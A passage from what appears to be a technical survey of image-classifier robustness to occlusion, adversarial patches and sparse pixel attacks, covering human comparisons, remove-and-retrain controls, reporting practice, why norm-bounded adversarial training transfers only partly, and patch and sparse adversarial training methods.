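Kassaw and colleagues also compared networks with people, using video frames in which other objects happened to be in the way. They chose 552 images, eight for each of the 23 classes at each of three levels of occlusion, and left out small or blurry ones. Twenty people labelled 200 images each, so about seven people saw each image. They answered a series of narrowing questions, such as "Is an animal present?", so they didn't have to remember 23 classes. The researchers removed two people who did unusually badly compared with others who had seen the same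 images. The researchers had trained the networks only on unoccluded objects.

| Observer | No occlusion | Up to half hidden | More than half hidden | Last column as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| people | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% | 84% |
| Swin, trained on blended images | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% | 82% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% | 77% |
| ViT | 67.4% | 66.3% | 61.4% | 91% |

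People's accuracy fell by almost 15 points between the first occlusion level and the last. Much of a network's drop may therefore be unavoidable, so it would be unfair to attribute all of it to a weakness. The best network was 2.8 points behind people on the most heavily occluded objects, but with only 184 images per level, this gap could easily be due to chance.

Swin fell further behind people when the researchers drew grids and slanted lines over the objects instead of solid boxes. In a separate trial, five new people labelled 50 images each. At the highest level of occlusion, Swin trailed people only slightly with solid boxes, but by about nine points more with grids and lines. Relative to people, Swin also did worse with patterns of small squares, up to 4 pixels wide, than with larger squares. People could still recognize the objects in these images, so lost information can't explain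 Swin's extra errors.

None of these networks was adversarially trained, and nobody had aimed the occluders at the features a network relied on. To judge an attack, people need to label the attacked images themselves, especially when the masks are large. A patch that covers 0.2% of a photograph rarely hides an object, but a 5 by 5 square may cover the whole head of a CIFAR-10 cat.

### Retraining on covered images

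A network trained on covered images provides a similar check without human volunteers. If that network can classify covered images, they still contain enough evidence to identify the class, and the original network failed to use it.

The best-known version is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced it in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018; conference version 2019). They designed it to answer the objection to deletion curves that deleting pixels makes images unlike any in the training set, so accuracy might fall even if the pixels were unimportant.

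1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share of pixels with the average colour, in both sets.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and test it on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for shares from 10% to 90%, with five networks for each setting.

A test with pixels ranked at random showed that the objection was serious. Replacing 90% of the pixels reduced an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.7% to 0.5%. Networks retrained on images altered in this way reached 63.5%, so retraining recovered 63 of the 76 points lost.

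In an artificial test with 16 features, only four of them informative, Hooker and colleagues removed the uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as it would if the ranking had correctly put the informative features first. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed level until they began removing informative features.

ROAR also changed the assessment of some popular pixel rankings. ImageNet networks retrained with the top 90% of pixels removed kept 66.8% accuracy when plain gradients ranked the pixels and 68.2% when integrated gradients did. Removing pixels at random lowered accuracy more than either method. VarGrad, which ranks pixels by how much their gradients vary across noisy copies of the image, lowered accuracy to 10.4%.

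Part of VarGrad's lead may come from the shape of its masks, which tend to cover whole objects. Song and colleagues found that smoothing an attribution map with a Gaussian filter improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although smoothing can't add information about the network.

The shape of a mask can also inflate the retrained network's accuracy. If the mask follows the outline of a cat, the network can learn to recognise the cat from the shape of the hole. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reports that a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 masks alone, with no pixel values, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for full images.

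A fill that is harder to spot replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, using weights of 1/6 for direct neighbours and 1/12 for diagonal ones, plus a little noise. With this fill, rankings of attribution methods hardly depended on whether the model was retrained. When pixels were removed in order of importance, the correlation between results with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84.

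For a robustness test, it is simpler to keep the attack's fill and retrain on random masks, which can't reveal the class. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) divided photographs into 16 patches and fine-tuned existing networks with one random patch deleted from half of the training images. They then deleted from each test image the patch whose removal did the most harm.

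| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy without the worst patch |
|---|---|---|
| before fine-tuning | 76.1% | 41.9% |
| after fine-tuning | 76.9% | 54.0% |

Fine-tuning recovered 12 of the 34 points lost, so at least a third of the drop was avoidable. The other 22 points could reflect missing evidence or a weakness that this training didn't fix.

The control has limits, some of which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. The retrained network is a different network from the one under test, so its success doesn't make the original more robust. It may also have learned to use features that the original didn't use. Fine-tuning reduces this concern. Hesse and colleagues found that the fine-tuned ResNet-50's probability for the correct class differed from the original's by 0.049 on average, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG network.

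The control for an adversarially trained network should have the same adversarial training plus random occlusions. Otherwise, the two networks differ in both adversarial training and exposure to occlusions. Wu and colleagues' comparison of face recognisers comes close to this. Their rectangle-trained network resisted patches that usually fooled the PGD-trained one, so the patches had left enough of the face visible to identify the person.

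### When the robust network starts lower

Adversarially trained networks usually have lower clean accuracy than standard networks, which makes their accuracy drops harder to compare. In an invented example, occlusion lowers a standard network's accuracy from 95% to 60% and a robust network's from 88% to 55%.

| Measure | Standard | Robust | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| accuracy under occlusion | 60% | 55% | standard, by 5 points |
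| points lost | 35 | 33 | robust, by 2 points |
| share of clean accuracy kept | 63.2% | 62.5% | almost level |
| attack success rate, if no error turns into a correct answer | 36.8% | 37.5% | almost level |
| attack success rate, if occlusion corrects two of the standard network's errors per 100 images | 38.9% | 37.5% | robust, by 1.4 points |

The last row needs explanation because occlusion sometimes corrects a wrong answer, for example by hiding a second object that had misled the network. If two of the standard network's 60 correct answers were wrong before occlusion, only 58 of the original 95 stayed correct, and the attack succeeded on 37 of 95. The retained share doesn't reflect this because it compares only totals. The attack success rate always equals one minus the retained share for attacks that stop at the first wrong label and count images that were wrong from the start as failures.

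The near tie may also hide a real difference. Suppose the standard network correctly classifies all 88 images that the robust network does, plus seven harder ones. Under occlusion, the robust network still gets 55 of the 88 shared images right, or 62.5%. The standard network gets 60 of them right (68%) if it fails on all seven harder images, but only 53 (60%) if it gets all seven right. A tester can check for a difference by comparing the networks on images that both classify correctly before occlusion, and then grouping those images by margin.

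Someone choosing a network for a camera that gets dirty needs the accuracy under occlusion, because users experience every error, including those the network also makes on clean images. The attack success rate on shared images is the right measure for checking whether adversarial training changed a network's sensitivity.

The share of accuracy that a classifier keeps under occlusion can be misleading. The ViT in Kassaw and colleagues' comparison kept 91%, a larger share than people did, yet it misclassified 39% of the heavily occluded objects, compared with 20% for people. On the full test set of about 26,000 images, the same design's accuracy fell from 80.0% to 47.7%, so it kept 60%. The small sample in the comparison probably exaggerated the ViT's stability. Each occlusion level used different photographs, so nobody can compute an attack success rate from these figures.

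### Weak searches, borrowed rankings and too few draws

The controls so far help avoid overstating a network's weakness, but faults in the attack usually make the network look more robust than it is. Anyone can confirm a failure by running the network again on the altered image. An attack that finds no failure may have been too weak, as the sparse attacks on CIFAR-10 networks showed.

A tester should run at least two attacks that work differently, increasing the number of queries for each until its success rate levels off. It also helps to try each attack on a network with a known weakness, such as one trained on images where a small coloured square reveals the class, because an attack that can't find the square won't find subtler weaknesses.

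The right comparison for a search that tries 25 masks is the best of 25 random masks. If 5% of mask positions change an image's label, one random mask succeeds 5% of the time, but at least one of 25 succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72%.

A ranking computed on one network may miss what another relies on. Jain and colleagues tested this with LIME, an attribution method that switches patches on and off at random and fits a linear model to the results. They removed the top patches according to four rankings: the network's own, one from a copy trained from a different random start, one from a different architecture, and a random one. The vision transformer's own ranking changed its predicted labels fastest, followed by the copy's, and the other two had little effect. For the ordinary ResNet-50, all four rankings worked about equally well, because black patches did so much damage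 wherever they were placed. After the ResNet was retrained with half of the patches removed, its own ranking also worked best.

The earlier tests, which removed the most or least salient patches, used an ordinary ResNet-50's saliency map to choose the patches for every network. This probably made the transformer and the adversarially trained ResNet look less sensitive than they are to losing the patches most important to them. When comparing a standard network with a robust one, a tester should rank the features separately for each network, then test both networks with both rankings.

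With noise, the usual fault is too few draws. If none of n independent draws changes the label, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

$$1-0.05^{1/n}\approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ten draws without an error are compatible with a failure rate of 26%, a hundred with 3% and a thousand with 0.3%. Ten draws per image are therefore enough to estimate average accuracy over thousands of images, as Moayeri and colleagues did, but too few to show that any one image is safe.

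### What a sound report states

The table lists what a reader needs in order to tell a weakness from an artefact.

| Item | What to state | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| corruption | mask shape, content or noise level, and an area limit that holds for every image, not just for the batch average | comparing attacks of different sizes |
| accuracy | clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and attack success rate, with the number of images and the margin of error | confusing a low start with a large drop |
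| shared images | results on images that both networks classify correctly, grouped by margin | comparing easy images with hard ones |
| ranking | the method, and the network that produced it | testing features that only another network uses |
| search | attacks, queries and restarts, and whether success had levelled off | mistaking a weak search for robustness |
| random control | masks with the same area, shape and fill, and the same number of tries | crediting the location with damage that any mask would do |
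| fills | a separate result for each, and the worst result per image | mistaking a reaction to one pattern for reliance on the hidden region |
| noise | draws per image, and whether a failure means one bad draw or a bad average | calling an image safe after a few lucky draws |
| people | how many took part, whom the researchers excluded, and accuracy on the same attacked images | blaming the network for missing evidence |
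| retrained network | training method, masks used in training, clean accuracy and accuracy under the same attack | treating an avoidable failure as unavoidable |

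## Why norm-bounded robustness carries over only in part

Suppose an adversarially trained network fails when an attacker covers a small part of the image, and controls have ruled out missing evidence and a reaction to the fill. The network may never have seen a large local change during training. Or training may have changed which features it uses and left it dependent on too few of them. More varied training images could fix the first problem, while the second may call for a different training objective.

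Neither ordinary nor adversarial training includes large local changes. If the lack of such examples were the only problem, adversarial training would leave resistance to occlusion roughly unchanged rather than reduce it.

### Changes that training never covered

In Wu and colleagues' comparison of face recognisers, training on rectangles instead of PGD perturbations improved resistance to patches. Experiments like this one, which supply examples that norm-bounded training lacks, are the best evidence that the lack matters.

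Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2023) tested the limits of this kind of training in *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations*. They built 22 disguises like those people use to get forbidden pictures past automatic filters, such as pasting icons over a photograph or blending it with a coloured pattern. They tuned each disguise until it fooled a strong network but left at least 48 of 50 sample images recognisable. Networks could train on 19 of the disguises, and the other three were reserved for testing. A network gets credit for an image only if it picks the correct class, out of 16 broad classes, under all three test disguises.

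Even small networks became accurate on the 19 disguises they trained on, but they improved much less on the other three. The gains on those three came mainly from training on similar disguises, as when added textures or text helped with coloured patterns. Training on examples of a change therefore helps, but only within a narrow range. Several large networks trained on no disguises clearly did better than a ResNet-200 trained on all 19, so networks can also become robust without such examples.

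Adversarial training at 4/255 lowered accuracy on the test disguises. Missing examples can't explain that loss, because the comparison network without adversarial training lacked the same examples. They also can't explain why all eight PGD-trained networks did worse than the ordinary one on Wu and colleagues' smallest face patches. Lower clean accuracy may account for part of both results, but adversarial training may also change the features a network uses.

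### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, analysed an artificial problem in which it must. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

$$x_1=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}\qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1}\sim\mathcal N(\eta y,\,1)$$

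The first feature is strong but sometimes wrong, and each of the others is almost pure noise, shifted slightly towards the label. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first feature gives the right label 95% of the time. Averaging the weak features shrinks their noise to a standard deviation of 0.01, so the shift of 0.03 is three standard deviations from zero and the average gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An ordinary classifier therefore does best by relying on the average.

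An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.06 can turn every shift of 0.03 into −0.03, and the average is then almost always wrong. The same attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean error rate of δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

against a budget of at least 2η. With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean examples can't exceed 19% under attack. They also proved that adversarial training of a standard type of linear classifier leads to one with accuracy p, both clean and under attack, which is what the strong feature gives alone.

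Chalasani and colleagues proved that adversarial training shrinks weak features, which explains how training reaches this result. The shrinking tends to begin when the perturbation budget, epsilon, exceeds a feature's strength, measured by how closely the feature tracks the label, and it is proportional to the excess. Here the weak features have a strength of 0.03, below the epsilon of 0.06, while the strong feature has a strength of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9.

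The table gives the accuracy of both classifiers when something happens to the strong feature.

| Change | Classifier using the strong feature | Classifier using the weak average |
|---|---|---|
| none | 95% | 99.9% |
| every feature moved by 0.06 against the label | 95% | 0.1% |
| noise of σ = 1 on the strong feature | 81% | 99.9% |
| strong feature covered (set to 0) | 50%, by guessing | 99.9% |
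| strong feature set to the wrong label | 0% | 99.9% |

The model therefore predicts that when an attacker covers or rewrites a strong feature, robust classifiers fail and ordinary ones are unaffected. In practice, ordinary classifiers can fail too. Gupta and colleagues' painted strokes fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 almost every time.

### Whether a network can have both

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) added a second attacker to the artificial problem. This attacker can make changes whose absolute values sum to at most 2, which is just enough to move the strong feature from one label to the other. They proved that any classifier's error rates under the two attacks average at least 50%, so no classifier can do well against both. The strong-feature classifier has an error rate of 5% under the first attack and 100% under the second,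 while the weak-average classifier has about 99.9% and 0.1%.

If photographs behaved like this, adding occlusions to the training images would be useless, because any gain would reduce robustness to small changes. Tramèr and Boneh tested this by adversarially training Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, an l1 budget of about 7.8, or both. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network resists both kinds of attack.

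| Training | Accuracy, l-infinity attacks | Accuracy, worse of l-infinity and l1 |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| l-infinity | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| l1 | 53.4% | 53.1% |
| both, using the worse attack on each image | not stated | 61.1% |

If the two attacks did not conflict, a single network could have reached 66.2% in the last column, the l1 network's accuracy under l1 attacks. The network trained on both came within about five points of that. The attacks do conflict, but much less than in the artificial problem, and adding l1 attacks to training removes most of the l-infinity network's weakness. For these two threats at these budgets, that weakness therefore comes more from the lack of l1 examples in training than from incompatible features. An l1 attack is usually sparse but can still spread its changes over many pixels, so the balance could be different for a patch that hides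 an entire head.

Real data shows some of the same pattern as the artificial problem. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers on MNIST and found that the robust one gave no weight to features below a certain correlation with the label. They then trained an ordinary classifier on only the better-correlated features, and it was robust without adversarial training. As they added weaker features, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. Because they changed the features directly, the experiment shows that dropping weak features can cause norm-bounded robustness, at least in a linear classifier. They didn't test the effect of covering the remaining features.

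### Attribution span

In deep networks, researchers have looked for narrower features with attribution maps. In 2023, Yin, Yao and colleagues, in *AGAIN*, compared ordinary and PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10 using class activation maps, which resemble Grad-CAM but weight the feature maps by the network's final-layer weights instead of gradients. They defined attribution span coverage as the share of the map's N cells that exceed half of its highest value:

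$$\mathrm{ASC}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[M_i>0.5\,M_{\max}\big]$$

Average coverage was 54.9% for an ordinary ResNet-18 and 51.8% for a PGD-trained one. For VGG-16, the averages were 46.8% and 43.7%. The ordinary network had higher coverage on 79% of images with ResNet-18 and 74% with VGG-16, so the direction is fairly consistent, but a difference of three points is small. Coverage also depends heavily on the map's highest value. A map with values of 10, 6, 6 and 2 has a coverage of 75%. Raising the first value to 13 lowers coverage to 25%, although the other regions contribute as much as before.

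Yin and colleagues then erased the parts of each image where the two networks' spans differed. They tested each network only on images it had classified correctly, so clean accuracy started at 100%.

| Network | Clean images, erased | PGD images, intact | PGD images, erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 79.4% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| ResNet-18, PGD-trained | 84.4% | 76.9% | 72.3% |
| VGG-16, ordinary | 65.3% | 0.3% | 4.3% |
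| VGG-16, PGD-trained | 85.5% | 76.6% | 71.7% |

They concluded that adversarially trained networks ignore these regions, which matter for clean images but hardly at all for attacked ones. The figures support a weaker claim, because the PGD-trained ResNet-18 lost 15.6 points on clean images when the regions were erased and so can't have been ignoring them. It lost less than the ordinary network, but one would expect that from a mask that mostly covers places where the ordinary network's span was wider. They did not compare these losses with those from erasing random regions of the same area.

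Yin and colleagues widened the span during training by weighting the network's late features with a mixture of the final-layer weights for the correct class (60%) and for a random wrong class (40%). This brings in features that would get little weight from the correct class alone. They also mixed feature statistics between images. For ResNet-18, the two changes together raised clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.9% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.7% to 49.3%. In a separate test with 20 rounds of PGD, widening the span alone raised accuracy from 42.4% to 52.7%, while mixing the statistics raised it only to 44.7%.

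Norm-bounded robustness therefore doesn't seem to require a narrow span. Yin and colleagues tested only norm-bounded attacks, so it remains unknown whether a wider span protects against occlusion.

### Features shared between classes

The range of features can also change during adversarial training. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, studied features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A network's score for a class is a sum of contributions, each a feature's value multiplied by its weight for that class. Wei and colleagues averaged these contributions over attacked test images of each class, giving one vector A_i per class, and compared every pair:

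$$C_{ij}=\frac{A_i\cdot A_j}{\|A_i\|_2\,\|A_j\|_2},\qquad \mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\ne j}\max(C_{ij},0)$$

Suppose the features are wheels, a rounded roof and a cargo box. If their contributions are (2, 1, 0) for cars and (2, 0, 1) for trucks, the cosine similarity between the two classes is 4/5 = 0.8. If the network comes to rely mostly on the roof and the box, with contributions of (0.5, 2, 0) and (0.5, 0, 2), the similarity falls to about 0.06.

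On CIFAR-10, class attribution similarity (CAS) rose until the network reached its best robust accuracy, at epoch 108 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training images). CAS then fell, along with accuracy on attacked test images, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. Wei and colleagues suggest that late in training, the network can reduce its training loss further only by giving less weight to features that classes share, such as wheels, which raise the score for "truck" as well as "automobile".

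Grad-CAM maps compare the best and final versions of the network on images that only the best version classified correctly under attack. For one car, the best version's map covers most of the body, including a wheel, while the final version's map covers only the roof. This suggests that a sticker on the roof would be an effective attack on the final version. But these are selected examples of failure, and the attacks were norm-bounded.

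The link between shared features and robustness is a correlation, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge. Replacing hard labels with another network's probabilities preserved the shared features and robust accuracy, but new labels also change much else about training. An easy next step would be to run an occlusion search on the best and final versions of the same network. Both versions have the same design and were trained on the same kind of perturbation, so a lack of occlusion examples in training couldn't explain a difference between them. A difference in margins could explain it, so the comparison would need images on which the two versions have equal margins.

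### Duplicate feature maps and a bias towards colour

In *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022) found that adversarially trained networks had more feature maps that were active almost everywhere for every image in the data set. They also had more maps that were nearly identical to each other, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. Both effects generally grew with robustness. A robust network therefore has fewer distinct maps than a less robust one with the same total number.

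Copies can protect a signal against noise, as in error-correcting codes, but they help less against occlusion because an attacker who covers the pixels that two feature maps both respond to disrupts both maps.

Carletti and colleagues argue that the loss of distinct maps pushes robust networks towards simple features such as colour. To test this, they replaced every pixel with the image's average colour. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, an ordinary ResNet-18 scored 8.0% and networks trained against l2 perturbations scored 15.6% to 17.6%. The robust networks did clearly better, but their accuracy from colour alone was still low.

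They then drew a coloured frame around each image. On ImageNet, a frame five pixels wide covers 8.7% of the picture and usually leaves the object untouched, yet it lowered the accuracy of robust networks more than twice as much as that of ordinary ones. Ordinary networks were trained on no more framed images than robust ones, so missing examples can't explain the larger drop either. The drop also doesn't come from hiding the object's important features, which is another reason to test several fills.

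A robust network may still contain features it doesn't use. Carletti and colleagues froze all but the last layer of their robust networks and retrained that layer on clean images. For a CIFAR-10 network with an l2 budget of 3, clean accuracy rose from 59.3% to 67.7%, while accuracy under attack fell from 22.9% to 8.7%. The earlier layers had evidently kept useful but fragile information that the original last layer gave little weight. A similar test is possible for occlusion. If retraining only the last layer on occluded images restored much of the accuracy lost to occlusion, the earlier layers must already have contained the necessary features.

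### Transfer to attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training helps against many changes outside the perturbation budget used in training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) measured this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* with six attacks on a hundred-class version of ImageNet: l1 perturbations, elastic warping, changes to JPEG-compressed data, fog, snow and a striped pattern called Gabor noise. The attacker optimises each one, for example by adjusting the brightness and direction of the snowflakes. Random snow and fog did little harm, but optimised snow did more damage than random snow even though its flakes were fainter.

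For each attack, they added up a network's accuracy at six strengths and divided by the total for networks trained against that very attack:

$$\mathrm{UAR}=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{accuracy of this network at strength }k}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{best accuracy from training on the attack}}$$

The last column of the table averages this score over the six attacks. The l2 budgets are converted to pixel values between 0 and 1.

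| Training | Clean accuracy | Score, l-infinity attacks | Mean score, six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| l-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| l-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| l2, 4.7 | 82.3% | 72.9 | 46.8 |
| l2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Kang and colleagues describe the resulting protection as slight, but an l-infinity budget of 4/255 tripled the mean score. The score's fall at larger budgets is harder to explain. Training at 32/255 permits every perturbation that training at 4/255 does, and many more, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the worse transfer. A larger budget exceeds the strength of more features, which would push more of their weights towards zero. The decline in clean accuracy probably contributes too, though it is proportionally smaller (16%, against 25% for the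 mean score).

The l2 network with a budget of 4.7 nearly matches the 4/255 network on clean images and l-infinity attacks but does better on the unforeseen attacks. This advantage doesn't show up in scores against l-infinity attacks. The choice of norm also matters for reliance on backgrounds, which is most clearly linked to large l2 budgets.

The budget may also explain some contradictory results on common corruptions, such as blur and bad weather, which no attacker optimises against the network. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that l-infinity training could strongly reduce accuracy, especially under fog and low contrast. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) reported that a well-chosen training budget improved accuracy and made predicted probabilities better match the true error rates.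 It also found that training on random noise can make a network overfit to the noise level used, and that adversarial training worked better. PatchMap's results suggest that adversarial training helps modestly against patches when the attacker doesn't search.

A classifier that resists two kinds of change separately may not resist both at once. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) found that l-infinity defences fail when the attacker first rotates or shifts the image and then adds small noise. Training on both kinds of attack helps only partly. Tramèr and Boneh's CIFAR-10 network, trained this way, kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker had to choose one attack per image, but 56.0% when the attacker could blend weaker versions of the two. An attacker using a sticker could similarly add faint noise to the rest of the picture.

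### A correlation near zero

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, July 2026) seems to show that robustness to small changes and robustness to large ones are unrelated. It reverses the usual attack by requiring the change to be at least a certain size while the network keeps giving the correct label. The image gradually turns into coloured noise. In a pilot with five people, recognition of the most heavily altered CIFAR-10 images fell to 8%, while the network still gave the original label with almost complete confidence.

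| CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy under PGD | Success of the label-keeping attack |
|---|---|---|
| undefended | 0% | 100% |
| JPEG compression of the input | 11% | 99% |
| random resizing and padding | 0% | 100% |
| adversarially trained | 45% | 100% |

Across the defences tested, the correlation between accuracy under PGD and resistance to this attack was about −0.02. Borji takes this as evidence that the two properties are independent, but the attack succeeded almost every time against every network, so resistance hardly varied. On MNIST it did not vary at all, so the correlation is undefined. A weaker version of the attack might have revealed differences in resistance between the networks.

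The comparison shows that adversarial training gave one network no protection against this attack. It is less relevant to occlusion than the phrase "large perturbation" suggests, because the network fails here by not changing its output when it should, whereas the failure under occlusion is an output change that should not happen.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers have shown by intervention that training on a type of image change improves resistance to that change, and that altering the perturbation budget used in training alters how well robustness transfers to other attacks. The evidence that narrower features cause failures under occlusion is weaker. The closest test comes from Input Gradient Distillation, the training method that spreads importance more evenly, but it may also have changed the networks' margins.

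An experiment with planted features would give a clearer answer. Following Tsipras and colleagues' model, an experimenter could add two cues to images that carry no class information. A small coloured square would indicate the right class in 95% of images, and a pattern spread over the whole image would always indicate it. The pattern would change each pixel by 4/255 in one data set and by 16/255 in the other. The experimenter would train networks on each data set, some normally and some adversarially with an epsilon of 8/255, and then cover the square.

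| Network, tested with the square covered | If adversarial training discards weak features | If networks only lack examples |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary, either pattern | keeps working | fails |
| adversarially trained, pattern of 4/255 | fails | fails |
| adversarially trained, pattern of 16/255 | keeps working | fails |
| adversarially trained with some squares covered, pattern of 4/255 | fails, or loses its norm-bounded robustness | keeps working |

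In the third row, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can erase the fainter pattern but not the stronger one, so the fainter pattern is the only one that adversarial training discourages the classifier from using.

The nearest equivalent on photographs, where nobody controls the cues, is to train four versions of one network: with adversarial training alone, with an added method that spreads importance, with added random occlusions, and with both additions. Spreading importance without occlusions should do little if the main problem is a lack of occluded training images, but it should help if the main problem is narrow features. The occlusion search should again use images that all four versions classify correctly, grouped by margin.

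## Training and certifying models against occlusion and sparse changes

The right defense depends on what might cover the image, whether an attacker can design the covering, and how serious an error would be. Training on corrupted images adds no computation when the network is in use, but researchers know how well it works only against the attacks they have tried. A certificate proves that no attack of a stated kind can change the predicted label, but it usually takes much more computation per image.

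| Threat | Remedy | Main cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| leaves, smoke or dirt that nobody designed | random occlusion in training, perhaps with a step that greys out the occluder | low, or a detector and several networks | accuracy on the occluders tested |
| one optimised patch | training on optimised patches | dozens of extra passes per training step | survival of the attacks tried |
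| a few scattered pixels | training on sparse attacks | hours of training, or under one hour with a one-step attack | survival of the attacks tried |
| patches from an attacker who sees only the outputs | a network built from parts | lower accuracy on similar classes | survival of the attacks tried |
| one patch of limited size, where errors are costly | masking with a certificate | at least 36 passes per image in a typical set-up | proof for each certified image |
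| any position of an occlusion, on a small network | a solver | possibly exponential time | proof for each image checked |

### Random occlusion and optimised patches

The simplest remedy is to paste randomly coloured patches at random places on the training images. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 with 8-by-8-pixel patches, which cover 6.25% of the image. Under the paper's strongest attack, the network trained this way had an error rate of 99.9%, compared with 100% for a normally trained network.

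Training on random patches is poor preparation for the worst-case patch, as a linear classifier illustrates. An 8 by 8 colour patch has 192 values. If the classifier weights them all equally, the worst pattern shifts their weighted sum from its mid-grey level by 24 times the standard deviation for random patterns. Training on random colours would practically never include a patch that harmful.

A weak attack would have made the occlusion-trained network look more robust than it was. When the attack placed patches at random and optimised only their colours, the network's error rate was 54.7% with ten rounds and three starting points, and 97.5% with 1,000 rounds.

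Rao and colleagues instead trained on patches whose colours and position they optimised together:

1. Start with random colours at a random position.
2. Move every value in the patch by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Try shifting the patch by two pixels up, down, left and right, and compute the loss each time.
4. Keep the shift that raises the loss most, or leave the patch in place if none does.
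5. Repeat from step 2, and return the most harmful patch found.

A version that needs less computation tries only one random direction in step 3. Half of each training batch stays clean. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs when the attack uses the full search.

| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
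| none | 9.7% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| random colours and position | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| optimised colours, fixed position | 10.1% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
| optimised colours, random position | 9.1% | 63.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| optimised colours, one-direction search | 8.7% | 62.8% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
| optimised colours, full search | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

Unlike norm-bounded training, patch training hardly affected clean accuracy. The full search looks best on CIFAR-10, but it used 125 forward passes per training batch, compared with 25 for random positions. When Rao and colleagues gave every method 50 passes, random positions did best on CIFAR-10, with an error rate of 35.7%, lower than anything in the table. The one-direction search still did best on traffic signs. When compute is limited, it therefore makes sense to try more rounds of colour optimisation before adding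 a location search.

Rao and colleagues kept these patches off the central 10 by 10 pixels so that the object stayed recognisable. Their results therefore show resistance to a harmful pattern beside the object. Resistance to a patch over the object's most important features remains untested, although Wu and colleagues' rectangle training suggests that networks can learn some of this resistance.

### Faster training against scattered pixels

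Zhong and Liu's sparse-trained networks resist scattered pixel changes well, but each training step needs 20 rounds of Sparse-PGD. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried using only one round. With 20 changed pixels on CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack from 36.2% to 0.0% for standard adversarial training and from 61.7% to 31.0% for TRADES.

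The standard network had learned to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. In l-infinity training, this happens because the single step has the wrong size. Here, it happened because the one-step attack changed the wrong pixels. Scaling the perturbation to various strengths made little difference, and accuracy never fell below 69.1%.

Sparse attacks also make the training loss unusually jagged. Suppose that changing pixel A raises the loss by 2.00 and changing pixel B raises it by 1.99. A tiny adjustment to the weights can make B the worse of the two, and the training gradient then comes from a quite different image. Zhong and colleagues proved a bound on this jump. For two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, with worst perturbations δ₁ and δ₂,

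$$\|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\|\le A\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+B\,\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|+4C$$

where A, B and C are constants of the network. The first term vanishes as the two settings approach each other, but the others need not. The distance between δ₁ and δ₂ can be much larger for sparse attacks than for norm-bounded ones, because the two perturbations may have no pixels in common.

Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss in two ways. First, they take a weighted average of the loss on the attacked image (weight α) and the loss on the clean image (weight 1 − α). This multiplies the B term by α and reduces the last term to 2(1 + α)C. Second, they use soft labels, such as 90% cat and 10% dog, which limit how fast the loss itself can change.

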